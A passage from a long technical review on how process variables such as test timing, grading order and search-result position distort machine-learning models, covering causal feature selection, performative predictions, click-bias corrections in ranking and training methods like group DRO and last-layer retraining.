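A developer who finds that a model relies on a process variable is not always right to remove it. A clinician's request for a blood test or a prescription can carry information that the rest of the record lacks. In the anaesthesia records that Rusanov and colleagues studied, gravely ill patients had almost seven times as many days with medication orders as healthy ones. Agniel and colleagues showed that the timing of tests is strongly linked to survival, and they also say that researchers can use such processes to learn about patients' health if they model them explicitly. For example, a model given the times of a ward's routine rounds could distinguish a routine 4 a.m. sample from one that a worried doctor requested.

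The main argument for removing such signals is that causal relationships hold when circumstances change, while other correlations may not. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes how developers of clinical models apply this idea by choosing predictors for their causal relation to the illness, which should leave fewer variables that differ between hospitals. Some developers accept only causes of the illness, and others also accept its consequences.

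### Sixteen prediction tasks

Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this argument on 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset covered several domains, such as different groups of people. In the diabetes task, the domains were racial groups, so the researchers could train a model on some groups and test it on others. Using published research, they sorted the features of each task by hand:

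- Causal features almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. For diabetes, these included education and former smoking.
- Arguably causal features also include those with a plausible or two-way effect. Obesity can lead to diabetes, but insulin treatment can also cause weight gain.
- Anti-causal features are consequences of the outcome, such as high blood pressure.

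The main comparison covered about 42,000 models. In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature were the most accurate in both the old and the new domains, within the margin of error. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly less from the old domains to the new ones than that of the causal models. The causal models lost less accuracy only when predicting hospital deaths, where they just predicted the more common outcome. In the five tasks with anti-causal features, adding these to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. Methods designed to learn stable causal relations did no better than ordinary models that used the arguably causal features.

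The strict causal models often had very little information. In two intensive care tasks, they used 5 of 7,491 features. Models using the arguably causal features are a fairer comparison, and their fall in accuracy was indistinguishable from that of the full models in 15 of the 16 tasks.

These results are better evidence for keeping symptoms than for keeping time stamps. High blood pressure doesn't cause diabetes, but the biological link between them is much the same everywhere, whereas a hospital can quickly change its testing hours. Nastl and Hardt name two tasks in which causal methods may help: predicting pneumonia deaths outside hospital, and predicting hospital deaths after a change in the clinical information system. Both involve a change in how people treat patients or record their care.

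### When does an unstable signal do more harm than good?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* that the features labelled causal were often not stable. They examined three tasks in which the full models had a particularly large lead. In these tasks, the relation to the outcome varied strongly between domains for many supposedly causal features, such as race and place of birth in the income task, but hardly varied for many of the other features. They conclude that the labels were wrong or that unrecorded causes interfered.

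That defends the theory but doesn't make it easier to apply. Nastl and Hardt consulted the research on each task to identify the causes, and most developers would have no better method. They also repeated their tests with individual features added or removed, and the conclusion held with few exceptions.

Machlanski and colleagues illustrate their point with artificial data from the formula

y = a × x + s × b × r + noise

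Here x is the causal feature, r stands for the other features, and s is the strength of r's relation to the outcome. In training, s is 1. Suppose there is only one other feature, b is 1, r is unrelated to x, and r and the noise each have a variance of 1. With plenty of training data, the average squared error in a new setting is (1 − s)² + 1 for a model with both features and s² + 1 for a model with x alone:

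| Relation of r to the outcome | Error with both features | Error with x alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (s = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Half as strong (s = 0.5) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Gone (s = 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Reversed (s = −1) | 5 | 2 |

The extra feature, r, is worth keeping as long as its effect retains more than half its original strength. If the effect reverses, r adds three times as much error as it used to remove. The formula treats x and r alike except that only the effect of r can change, so the result depends on how stable that effect is and would be the same if r were a cause.

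*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation for why the full models succeed. An unrecorded cause may affect both the inputs and the outcome, and may differ between places. Other features then help by acting as proxies for it. For example, a test request can stand in for something that a doctor noticed but didn't record. The request will help at another hospital only if doctors there order tests for similar reasons.

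Reddy and colleagues compared the same three groups of features. Boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of data, were 69.9% accurate in new domains with the causal features, 76.7% with the arguably causal ones and 77.0% with all of them. For a simple neural network, the figures were 69.7%, 73.8% and 73.3%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from including the arguably causal features.

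A developer can also keep some non-causal features and drop others. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. One symptom keeps its relation to the disease in a new population, while the other shifts by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of its random variation. The two causes shift by the same amount, but their effects on the disease stay the same. The average squared errors in the new population are:

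- 1 for a model with the causes alone;
- 1/2 for a model with the causes and the stable symptom;
- 1/3 + t²/9 for a model with everything.

The model that uses all the features has the lowest error until t reaches about 1.22. At t = 3 its error is 1.33, which is higher than that of the model that uses only the causes. But even after a large shift, the best of the three models uses a symptom, which is a non-causal feature.

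Developers rarely know t in advance. Kostin and colleagues prove for linear models that a few labelled cases from the new population can be enough to choose between two candidates, and that the number needed is inversely proportional to the difference in their errors. A large shift is therefore easy to detect. In their simulations, four cases were too few to choose reliably after a moderate shift, and eight worked much better.

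### What happens when people act on the prediction

Even an accurate and stable signal may be useless to the person who receives it. A doctor who has just requested a blood culture gains little from an alert based on that request. The same alert could help a manager who has to find beds for patients on twenty wards and hasn't seen any of them.

Using the model can also weaken the signal. Suppose a ward takes 100 blood samples at 4 a.m., and 40 of them come from gravely ill patients. A new model treats night-time tests as a warning sign, and nurses respond to its alerts by taking blood from another 100 patients, 5 of whom are gravely ill. Now only 45 of the 200 samples, or 22.5%, come from gravely ill patients, but the model still uses the 40% rate from before its alerts led to extra tests.

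A prediction can also change the outcome, and researchers call such predictions performative. In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) argue that performative predictions create new responsibilities for developers, users and regulators, and that research on the ethics of algorithms has given these predictions little attention compared with bias and discrimination.

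*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam et al., 2025) shows that a model can harm patients and still perform well after deployment, so a hospital may not see a fall in accuracy that would alert it to the harm. Suppose that patients admitted at night have had to wait longer for treatment, and 40% of them died, compared with 20% of similar patients admitted by day. A model that uses the hour of admission will correctly predict 40% mortality for the night patients. If doctors take this to mean that treatment is hopeless and withhold it, at least 40% of night patients will still die, and the new records will seem to confirm the prediction.

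If the hospital instead responds by adding night staff, deaths might fall to 20%. The model would then look badly wrong even though it had helped save lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend judging a model by its effect on treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

### Forecasting a ruling and advising a judge

Courts raise the further problem that a factor can predict a decision well without being a good reason for it. Chen, who built the asylum models with Eagel, writes a ruling as

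ruling = f(X) + ε

where X contains the factors that ought to improve a prediction and ε is whatever they leave unexplained. A second group of factors, W, ought not to improve it. They should affect neither the ruling nor how predictable it is. Chen's examples of W include the result of a football game. Among asylum applicants without a lawyer, the chance of success was 3.7 percentage points higher after the team won than after it lost. The most accurate forecast would use the result, which is why Chen warns that accuracy is not always a good thing.

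Chen bases the distinction on the principle that people should be judged only on what they can control. That doesn't quite work for asylum, because applicants can't control their nationality, yet the danger in their country is central to their claim. It seems better to ask whether the factor counts as a reason under the rule the judge is applying. The comparison also has to be between cases with the same X, such as two prisoners who both have lawyers.

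Whether a factor belongs in a model depends on what the model is for. Suppose a parole board releases 60% of prisoners with a certain kind of case when it hears them early in a session, but only 30% when it hears them late. A lawyer telling a client what to expect from a late hearing needs the 30% figure. The forecast should include when in the session the hearing falls, whether the drop comes from tired judges or from how the cases were scheduled.

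A model that advises the board has a different task, which is to help decide whether this prisoner should be released. If the cases are alike, the late slot is no reason to refuse. A model that recommends refusal because of it would turn a pattern in past rulings into a rule for future ones. In Guerdan's notation, the lawyer needs a prediction of Y, the ruling the board will record, while the board needs advice about Y*, the ruling the prisoner deserves.

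People who favour algorithms in court often cite the parole study, arguing that a machine doesn't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou (2022), in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, objects that the evidence is too doubtful for this purpose. Citing it makes the courts look worse than they may be, which can damage trust in them and make almost any replacement seem an improvement. People who make this argument also overlook where a model's labels come from. If developers train the model on the board's rulings and include each case's slot in the day's schedule, it can learn to recommend fewer releases before lunch.

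### Should a model use the hour of a blood test?

Suppose a hospital is building a model to predict which patients will become gravely ill within a day, and the developers are considering using the hour of the latest blood test as an input. They can decide whether to include it by answering five questions.

1. What is the prediction for? If the hospital wants to estimate how many intensive care beds it will need tomorrow, the hour may be useful even if it only reflects what doctors suspect. If the model is meant to find patients whom doctors have overlooked, the hour is a poor input, and the developers should test the model on patients for whom nobody has yet taken action.

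2. Does the hour exist when the model runs? A prediction made at midnight can't use a sample from 4 a.m. The developers also need to know whether the time in the database is that of the request, the sample or the result. If the hour is not yet available, they must leave it out whatever the purpose.

3. Is its relation to illness stable? The staff can tell them why tests happen at night and whether the rounds are about to change. Records from before and after an earlier change would show how much of the signal survived. If a change is likely, the developers can keep a second model without the hour and use newly labelled cases to decide when to switch.

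4. Will using the model alter the signal? A forecast that only the bed manager sees probably won't affect when nurses take blood. Alerts on the ward might, so the developers would have to keep checking how many of the patients tested at night are gravely ill.

5. Is the hour a fair ground for the decision? It raises little concern in an estimate of total demand, because nobody's treatment depends on their own score. It matters a great deal if two patients need the last intensive care bed. If their condition is the same and one had blood taken at 4 a.m. only because the morning round starts at that end of the ward, the hour shouldn't give either of them priority. If a nurse took the sample early because the patient seemed confused, the confusion may be a good reason, and the model should receive that information directly.

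## How can order and timing be corrected in the records?

If developers decide that a process variable should not affect a model's predictions, they can often deal with it before choosing a learning algorithm. The people who make the records can break the link between the process and the label, or at least write down enough about the process for someone to correct for its effect later.

### Shuffling the work

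For the essays, the easiest correction is to change the default setting in grading software. The four largest systems, which together hold over 90% of the American and Canadian market, all default to sorting submissions by surname. Pei and colleagues recommend presenting them in random order instead.

Shuffling removes the link with surnames, but within a single assignment the essays graded late still lose points. Two graders can even out that loss by working through the pile in opposite directions and averaging their scores. Suppose there are 41 essays and each one loses 0.1 points more than the one graded before it. The first essay loses nothing with one grader and 4 points with the other, while the middle essay loses 2 points with both, so every essay's average score drops by 2 points. The losses match exactly only if both graders become stricter at the same steady rate.

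Random order helps only with future records, and it doesn't suit every kind of work. A hospital can't choose at random which patients to test at 4 a.m., and shuffling a search engine's results makes them worse for users.

### Recording the sequence

People don't always follow a shuffled queue, so the order they actually work in needs to be recorded too. A grader may put confusing essays aside until the end, which makes the late essays weaker on average despite the shuffling. If the software stores both the order it proposed and the order the grader followed, researchers can compare essays by their proposed position, which depended only on chance.

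The record should also keep earlier versions of each entry, so that researchers can tell when somebody first entered a grade or a diagnosis. A system can do this by saving each change as a new version with its own time stamp instead of overwriting the old one.

### Cutting off the inputs at the moment of prediction

To prevent label leakage, developers need to know when each piece of information became available. Suppose a nurse takes blood at 4:00, the laboratory reports the result at 5:10 and a doctor enters a diagnosis at 9:00. A model that makes its prediction at 4:30 can use the fact that the nurse took blood, but not the result or the diagnosis. Developers therefore choose a prediction time for each training case and remove everything that became available later. They have to do the same with the test cases, or models can score higher by using leaked information.

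When hospitals finalise diagnosis codes after discharge, correcting the timing means removing every code from the current stay. The substitutes Ramadan and colleagues mention include codes from earlier visits, which cover long-term conditions such as diabetes, and doctors' notes and problem lists, which may contain diagnoses already known during the stay.

A cut-off does nothing about early information that reflects a clinician's suspicion, such as the fact that the nurse took blood at 4:00.

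### Deleting the column or fixing its value

With existing records, the obvious step is to delete the column that holds the process variable. This often fails because other inputs still reveal it. Suppose every essay in a set of old records deserves 80 points, and essays in the late half of the queue lose 2. The late half contains 80% of the essays by students with surnames from N to Z, but only 20% of those by students from A to M:

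| Surname | Average grade, early half | Average grade, late half | Average grade, all essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to M | 80 | 78 | 79.6 |
| N to Z | 80 | 78 | 78.4 |

A model trained without a column for the queue can learn only from the last column of this table, so it takes 1.2 points off for a late surname. *Isotonic Layer* (2026) describes the same problem in recommendation systems, where the scores of a model trained without a position feature include the effect of position.

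If the developer keeps the queue column, the model can compare essays from the same half, so it assigns the 2 points to the queue and none to the surname. When the model is in use, the developer enters "early" for every essay, and the model predicts 80 for everyone. *Linear-PAL* (2026), which treats position bias in ranking as shortcut learning, credits an earlier framework, PAL, with the idea of using position as an input.

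Deleting the queue-position column is safe if the remaining inputs contain no trace of the queue, as when the grading order was shuffled. Setting it to the same value for every record works in more situations, but only if some students with late surnames were graded early and some with early surnames were graded late. If graders always follow the alphabet, the records fit equally well whether a late place in the queue lowers the grade by 2 points and a late surname has no effect, or the other way round.

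Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out this condition for two-tower models, which many companies use to rank search results. One network, or tower, scores the item and another scores its position. Training adds the two scores to predict clicks:

P(click) = σ(position score + item score)

Here σ converts any number into a probability. When the company uses the model, it drops the position score, which produces the same ranking as giving every document the same position. But if a document appears only in position 3, the model can raise that position's score by one and lower the document's score by one without changing any prediction. If the document also appears in position 1, the model would have to change that position's score by the same amount. Each document doesn't have to appear in every position, as long as shared documents link all the positions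 in a chain.

Similar documents in different positions can serve the same purpose as identical ones if the model gives similar documents similar scores. This becomes harder with more features, because fewer documents are alike. Hager and colleagues recommend using fewer features or simpler networks when no shuffled data are available.

The model must also describe the effect of the process correctly. If graders become stricter only with weak essays, a single deduction for the late half will be too large for good essays and too small for weak ones. The data must also include every reason for an item's place in the queue. If graders leave long essays until last and the data don't include length, the model's estimate of the queue's effect will include part of the effect of length. Training can also introduce errors, because the usual penalty on large weights tends to spread an effect over all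 the inputs that reveal it, including the surname.

Setting a timing variable to the same value for every record also removes any useful information it carries. If patients have blood tests at night because a doctor is worried about them, setting every test to 4 p.m. makes those patients look healthier than they are. The method is better suited to cases where order or timing distorts the label, as in alphabetical grading, than to cases where it reflects the state of the case being recorded.

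A compromise is to hide the position from the model in a random share of the training examples. *Isotonic Layer* reports that this worked best on old data when the share was 15%, but brought no significant gain in any test with live users.

### Clicks on search results

Researchers have developed these corrections furthest for search engines, which learn from billions of clicks. People mostly look at the top of a results page, so an item can get few clicks because it is poor or because hardly anyone saw it. The examination model separates the two explanations:

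P(click) = P(the user looks at that place) × P(the item is relevant)

The first factor is the propensity, the chance that the user saw the item at all. Suppose a search engine shows two items 1,000 times each:

| | Item A, in place 1 | Item B, in place 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 200 | 150 |
| Clicks per showing | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Chance that the user looks | 100% | 25% |
| Estimated relevance | 0.20 | 0.60 |

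A got more raw clicks, but the share of users who found the result relevant after looking at it was three times as high for B. A ranker trained on the raw clicks would keep A on top, where it would go on collecting more clicks.

Dividing totals in this way requires many showings of the same item for the same query, and many queries occur only once. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, therefore apply the correction to each click while they train the ranker. They want relevant results to have low rank numbers (1 is the top), so they minimise

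sum over all clicks of (rank in the new list ÷ propensity in the old list)

Suppose the new ranker puts a relevant result in fifth place, which should add 5 to the sum. If users looked at the result's old place only a quarter of the time, the result adds 5/0.25 = 20 in a quarter of cases and nothing in the others, which averages 5. So the sum is correct on average, even though it leaves out relevant results that users missed. Results without a click don't count, so nobody has to work out whether the user rejected them or didn't see them.

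The proof assumes that every relevant result had some chance of being seen, that the propensities are right, and that they depend only on recorded information. Even if users make mistakes, the method finds the best ranker given enough data, as long as people who look at a result click more often when it is relevant and their mistakes don't depend on the result's position.

That last condition can fail if users trust the search engine and click on a top result because it is at the top. *From Click Modeling to Offline and Off-Policy Evaluation in Carousel Recommendation* (2026), a thesis on pages with several rows of swipeable items, found that clicks depended on position even for items that users had looked at. Dividing by the chance that a user looked at an item doesn't correct this. It wouldn't correct the essay grades either, since graders read the late essays but judged them more harshly.

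### How often do people look?

Joachims and colleagues estimate propensities with a small experiment. Before showing a page, the search engine swaps the top result with one from a randomly chosen place. If 20% of users click a result when it is in place 1 and 5% click it when it is in place 3, users look at place 3 a quarter as often as at place 1. This ratio is enough to compare rankers, because multiplying all the propensities by the same number doesn't change which ranker comes out best. The swaps make the results worse for some users, but much less so than shuffling the whole page would.

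The team tried this on a live search engine for scientific articles. They made swaps for seven days and trained rankers on clicks from 21 days. Then they mixed results from the corrected and uncorrected rankers in one list and compared how many clicks each one's results got. The corrected ranker won on 95 queries, lost on 60 and tied on 102.

Search logs may already contain variation in position that is useful for measuring its effect on clicks. When a company tests two rankers at once, the same result for the same query can appear in place 2 for some users and place 5 for others, and researchers can compare the click rates. This works if the difference in position is unrelated to how relevant the result was at the time. A news story that moves up the page because it has become topical would make the comparison misleading.

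Other methods estimate relevance and propensity together from ordinary clicks. This is difficult because the model multiplies the two, and different pairs of values can give the same product. Item B's 150 clicks fit a propensity of 0.25 and a relevance of 0.6, but they also fit a propensity of 0.75 and a relevance of 0.2, which would make B no better than A. In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) point out that nearly all existing methods give a single estimate with no indication of its reliability. Their method produces a range of plausible values for each number, although they describe the mathematics behind such ranges as a useful heuristic rather than an exact measure of uncertainty.

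### Rare looks and large weights

A propensity close to zero makes the corrected estimate noisy. Suppose an item has a relevance of 0.6 and the search engine shows it 1,000 times. In a position that users look at 25% of the time, it gets about 150 clicks, and the relevance estimate has a typical error of 0.05. In a position that users look at 1% of the time, it gets about 6 clicks, each weighted by 100, and the typical error grows to 0.24. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that such estimates can be far from the truth, so it can be unsafe to optimise a ranker for them.

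In simulations by Joachims and colleagues, the uncorrected ranker did better than the corrected one when there were few clicks. With more clicks, the uncorrected ranker hardly improved, while the corrected one approached the quality of a ranker trained on complete expert ratings.

A common remedy is clipping, which raises every propensity below some minimum to that minimum. With a minimum of 0.1, each of the 6 clicks counts 10 times instead of 100. The typical random error falls to 0.02, but clipping introduces a systematic error, lowering the average estimate from 0.6 to 0.06. Joachims and colleagues found that setting small propensities too high did little harm, whereas setting them too low could make the ranker much worse.

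*A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025) corrects for position bias without using propensities. It first models how the old system ranked the items. A second model then predicts clicks, using the part of each item's position that the first model can't explain. The paper reports better rankings than existing corrections on public and industrial data.

### When the old ranker was already good

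A good search engine puts relevant items at the top, so place and relevance are correlated in its logs. Suppose items in place 1 have an average relevance of 0.5 and those in place 3 an average of 0.1, and users always look at place 1 but look at place 3 only half the time. The click rates are then 0.5 and 0.05. If we attribute the whole difference to how often users look, we estimate a propensity of 0.1 for place 3 instead of 0.5. Dividing the click rate by 0.1 then makes the items there seem as relevant as those at the top. Underestimating a propensity, as here, is also more harmful than overestimating it.

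*Unconfounded Propensity Estimation for Unbiased Ranking* (2023) notes that methods that learn relevance and propensity together usually assume the two are independent, as they would be if the ranker that collected the clicks were weak. Several studies found that two-tower models performed worse as that ranker improved.

In *Unidentified and Confounded?*, Hager and colleagues argue that a strong old ranker does not cause this by itself, because a two-tower model takes both the position and the item's features as input and can separate their effects. In their simulations, models that matched the users' behaviour recovered the true effect of position even from the strongest old ranker. The estimates were wrong when the model was too simple, or when the researchers withheld 36 of the 136 features that the old ranker had used. These errors were larger when the old ranker varied its lists less.

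One remedy is to give more weight to items in positions where the old ranker rarely put them. This reduced the old ranker's influence when the lists varied at least a little, but not when each query always produced the same list. It also didn't correct errors that came from the model itself.

### The Baidu tests

Most of the early evidence for these corrections came from simulated clicks, which researchers often generated with the same examination model that the corrections assume. In 2022 the Chinese search engine Baidu released a log of 1.2 billion real searches, along with expert ratings of the results for about 7,000 queries. In the first tests on this log, four standard corrections did no better overall than training on the raw clicks.

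Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, found that the propensities used for weighting in those tests came ready-made from a software library rather than being estimated from Baidu's data. They also found that about a fifth of the documents were placeholders, and that a random ranking scored higher than all the published models.

The researchers cleaned part of the data, estimated the propensities from natural variation in where results appeared on the page, and repeated the comparison. A different method gave similar propensities, and both showed that users strongly favoured the top of the page. The corrections they could test for this bias predicted clicks better than the uncorrected model, but they brought little or no consistent improvement in the ranking of results, as judged by the experts' ratings. The choice of input features and training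 loss mattered far more.

The researchers also trained language models from scratch on the clicks. The scores below are DCG@10, which adds up the expert ratings of the first ten results and gives more weight to higher places:

| Correction | Trained on one result at a time | Trained on whole lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.25 | 8.48 |
| Propensity weighting | 6.30 | 7.45 |
| Two-tower model | 7.46 | not tested |
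| Relevance and propensity learned together | not tested | 7.80 |

A random ranking scored about 6.69. Only the two-tower model improved on its uncorrected counterpart, and the best model of all had no correction.

Hager and colleagues doubt that a lack of position bias is the explanation, since every method detected the bias. The ratings may be part of the problem, because the models learned from the ten results that users saw, whereas the experts also rated much weaker candidates from the top 1,000. Only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training clicks. Experts and users may also disagree about what is relevant, so a corrected ranker could be better at finding what users want without scoring higher with the experts.

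The natural variation may not have been random either. Hager and colleagues suspect that Baidu moved results up and down for reasons missing from the log, which could have distorted the propensities. They also stress that their findings apply only to this dataset.

### Richer models of what users do

Later work suggests that correcting for position alone is too simple. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, looked at Baidu searches with at least one click and found that only about 1.2% had more than two. Someone who has found a good answer stops, so other relevant results go without a click even if the user saw them. Yu and colleagues added a second propensity, the chance that a list gets any click at all, and gave less weight to lists with many good results. They compared this with earlier methods on 485,342 searches, using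 nDCG@10, a version of DCG@10 in which a perfect ranking scores 1:

| Correction | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.4948 |
| Weighting by position | 0.4925 |
| Relevance and propensity learned together | 0.4952 |
| The same, adjusted for a strong old ranker | 0.4983 |
| The same, using clicks on the other results | 0.5002 |
| Weighting by position and by list | 0.5020 |

The two methods that correct only for position again made practically no difference. The others helped significantly, but even the best raised the score by only 0.007.

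*RewardRank* (2025) scores whole lists instead of single results, and learns from whether users clicked on anything in the list. It reached a DCG@10 of 8.42 on Baidu's data, compared with 8.23 for the strongest uncorrected method tested and 7.88 for the better of two propensity-weighted methods. With *CLAX*, Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) made it practical to train more detailed models of user behaviour on over a billion Baidu searches, in about two hours on one graphics processor. They report that such models can rank better than two-tower models.

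Another approach is to replace the clicks. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, had a language model rate search results and trained rankers on its ratings. On a private Baidu dataset, these rankers scored 0.631, compared with 0.606 for rankers trained on corrected clicks. The click-trained rankers did better on frequent queries (0.627 against 0.620), perhaps because clicks reflect a page's authority and quality, which a language model can't easily judge from the text. The ratings may also have position bias, because the language model read the results in the search engine's original order.

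*Bayesian Rational Search Engine User* (Ma, 2026) questions whether position bias is only a distortion to remove. Users know that the search engine puts promising results first, so they reasonably start at the top and stop when looking further no longer seems worth the effort. How far they look therefore contains information about the results. An excellent result ends the search, and a very poor one can too if it makes the rest of the page seem hopeless. A mediocre result keeps the user looking. Ma trained a ranker on how far Baidu's users had looked, and its rankings agreed more closely with expert judgements than the rankings of comparable models trained on clicks.

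The same theory predicts that correction becomes harder as search engines improve. When the first result is usually good, fewer people look further down, so the log contains less evidence about which results should rank higher. Randomly swapping results can provide some of that evidence, but it makes the page worse for the users who see the swaps.

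## Which training methods reduce reliance on a shortcut?

Developers can't always repair the records, but they can still change how a model learns from them. For example, a hospital may have only old X-rays that carry traces of the scanners that made them, and no way to retake them in random order. The available methods depend mostly on whether the developer knows which cases carry the artefact, knows only which hospital or year each case came from, or knows neither.

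### When the artefact is labelled

The simplest method is to let some training cases count more than others. Suppose a parole board heard 100 cases late in a session and refused 90 of them, and heard 100 early and refused 50. The slot then predicts the ruling. To prevent this, the developer gives each combination of slot and outcome the same total weight:

| Combination | Cases | Weight per case | Total weight |
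|---|---|---|---|
| Late, refused | 90 | 0.56 | 50 |
| Late, granted | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| Early, refused | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Early, granted | 50 | 1 | 50 |

After weighting, refusals make up half of the late cases and half of the early ones, so the slot alone no longer predicts the outcome. As with propensity weighting of clicks, a few rare cases represent many missing ones. The ten late grants carry a quarter of the total weight, so one wrong label among them counts as much as nine late refusals. The weights also lower the overall refusal rate from 70% to 50%, so the model will predict too few refusals. Weights of 0.78, 3, 1.4 and 0.6, in the order of the table, avoid this by making refusals 70% of the weight in each slot.

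Reweighting can also create a shortcut. Suppose 80 of the 100 late prisoners have no lawyer and 80 of the 100 early ones do, and the board grants half of the requests made with a lawyer and a tenth of those made without one, regardless of the slot. A model that has the lawyer as an input gains nothing from the slot. But there are 18 grants among the late cases and 42 among the early ones, so if the developer gives all four combinations of slot and outcome equal weight, prisoners with lawyers appear to succeed 82% of the time when heard late and 58% when heard early. The model would then learn to associate late hearings with success. The developer should instead compare the slots separately for prisoners with and without lawyers, which would show no difference to correct.

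Equal weights don't guarantee equal accuracy either, because some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead trains the model on whichever group it currently handles worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as

minimise over θ: the maximum over groups g of (average loss of model θ on group g)

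Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and a group is a combination such as "late, granted". The algorithm keeps a weight for each group, raises it when the group's loss is high, and multiplies each training step by the weight of the case's group.

On its own, group DRO achieved little with large networks. A network that memorises every training case has almost no loss in any group, so focusing on the worst group's loss changes little. In recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where blond men are rare, group DRO with the usual settings classified 41.1% of the worst group correctly, the same as ordinary training. When Sagawa and colleagues added a much stronger penalty on large weights, which prevented memorisation, the figure rose to 86.7%. Ordinary training with a similarly strong penalty reached only 37.8%, so the improvement needed both group DRO and the stronger penalty.

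They then tuned all the methods and compared them on three tasks. Each cell gives the average accuracy, followed by the accuracy for the worst group:

| Task | Ordinary training | Equal group weights | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water birds or land birds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Blond hair | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

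The artefact in the third task comes from the crowdworkers who wrote the sentences, because they used words such as "never" and "nobody" unusually often in contradictions. Equal weights slightly reduced performance on the worst group in this task, apparently because the network fitted the rarest group at the expense of the others.

Group DRO treats the recorded label as correct. If tired judges refused prisoners who deserved release, the group "late, refused" contains wrong labels, and group DRO will raise that group's weight until the model reproduces them. The method is therefore better suited to artefacts that accompany correct labels than to artefacts that distorted the labels.

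### Penalties for using the artefact

Another approach adds a term to the training objective:

loss = prediction error + λ × dependence on the artefact

The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for independence. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes several ways to measure the dependence. In one, a second network is trained to identify each case's source, while the main network is trained to produce features that prevent this, as in the adversarial remedy for copycat driving. Another, CORAL, penalises differences between sources in the averages and covariances of their features.

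The developer has to decide whether a model's scores should be independent of the scanner overall or only among patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose an emergency scanner X-rayed 80 of 100 fractured hips and 30 of 100 healthy ones, and a clinic scanner X-rayed the rest. Fractures then make up 73% of the emergency X-rays and 22% of the clinic's. Even a perfect model would give the emergency X-rays higher scores on average, so a penalty on that difference would penalise correct predictions. A better penalty compares the scanners separately among fractured hips and among healthy ones, where a perfect model shows no difference. One of the variants that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested makes its comparisons this way.

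A penalty can also target the direction in a trained image model's internal activations that corresponds to the artefact. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes one such method, RR-ClArC. It finds the direction from labelled images with and without the artefact, then penalises the model if a small step in that direction changes its output. All the images used to find the direction should come from the same class. If most images with a watermark show sick patients and most without it show healthy ones, the direction will partly capture the disease, and the penalty will make the model less sensitive to the disease too.

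P-ClArC, a simpler related method, removes the component along that direction from every image. This also removes useful information if the artefact and the disease overlap in the network's activations, as they often do when training data are scarce.

### Retraining only the last layer

The methods above assume that the network has to learn different features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that it often has the right ones already. The last layer of a classifier adds up the features that the earlier layers have extracted:

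score = w₁ × (evidence from the bird) + w₂ × (evidence from the background) + …

If the network extracts both kinds of evidence but gives the background too much weight, changing the last layer is enough.

Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on bird photographs in which the background matched the type of bird 95% of the time. The network classified 73.8% of photographs correctly for the combination of bird and background on which it did worst. When they replaced the background with plain grey, it got 93.7% right without retraining. A network trained only on matching backgrounds scored 94% on grey, compared with 38.4% on ordinary pictures. These networks had been pretrained on a large collection of photographs, which may have supplied the bird features, but networks without pretraining gave similar results on simpler images.

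Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way and freeze everything except its last layer.
2. Collect a small held-back set in which every combination of label and artefact is equally common.
3. Retrain the last layer on this set.

DFR matched or beat far more expensive methods on standard tests. Held-back cases worked much better than reused training cases.

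These results also qualify the experiments by Shah and colleagues, in which networks used a simple feature, such as a digit, and seemed to ignore a harder one, such as a vehicle. Kirichenko and colleagues used similar pictures and found that networks with 0% accuracy on mismatched pairs could still contain enough information about the harder half to classify it well. This was not true when the simple feature always matched the label in training and the other feature was much harder to learn, as with digits and vehicles. When even 1% of the training pictures were exceptions, Kirichenko and colleagues could recover the vehicle too.

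Medical images are a harder test for deep feature reweighting (DFR), which retrains only a model's last layer. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy on these images but still leave the model susceptible to spurious correlations. One possible reason is that a single feature may respond both to a fracture and to how the emergency scanner renders bone, in which case no choice of last-layer weights can separate the two.

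### When only the hospital or the year is known

A developer who can't label the artefact may still know where each case came from. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses the differences between these sources, or environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the objective as

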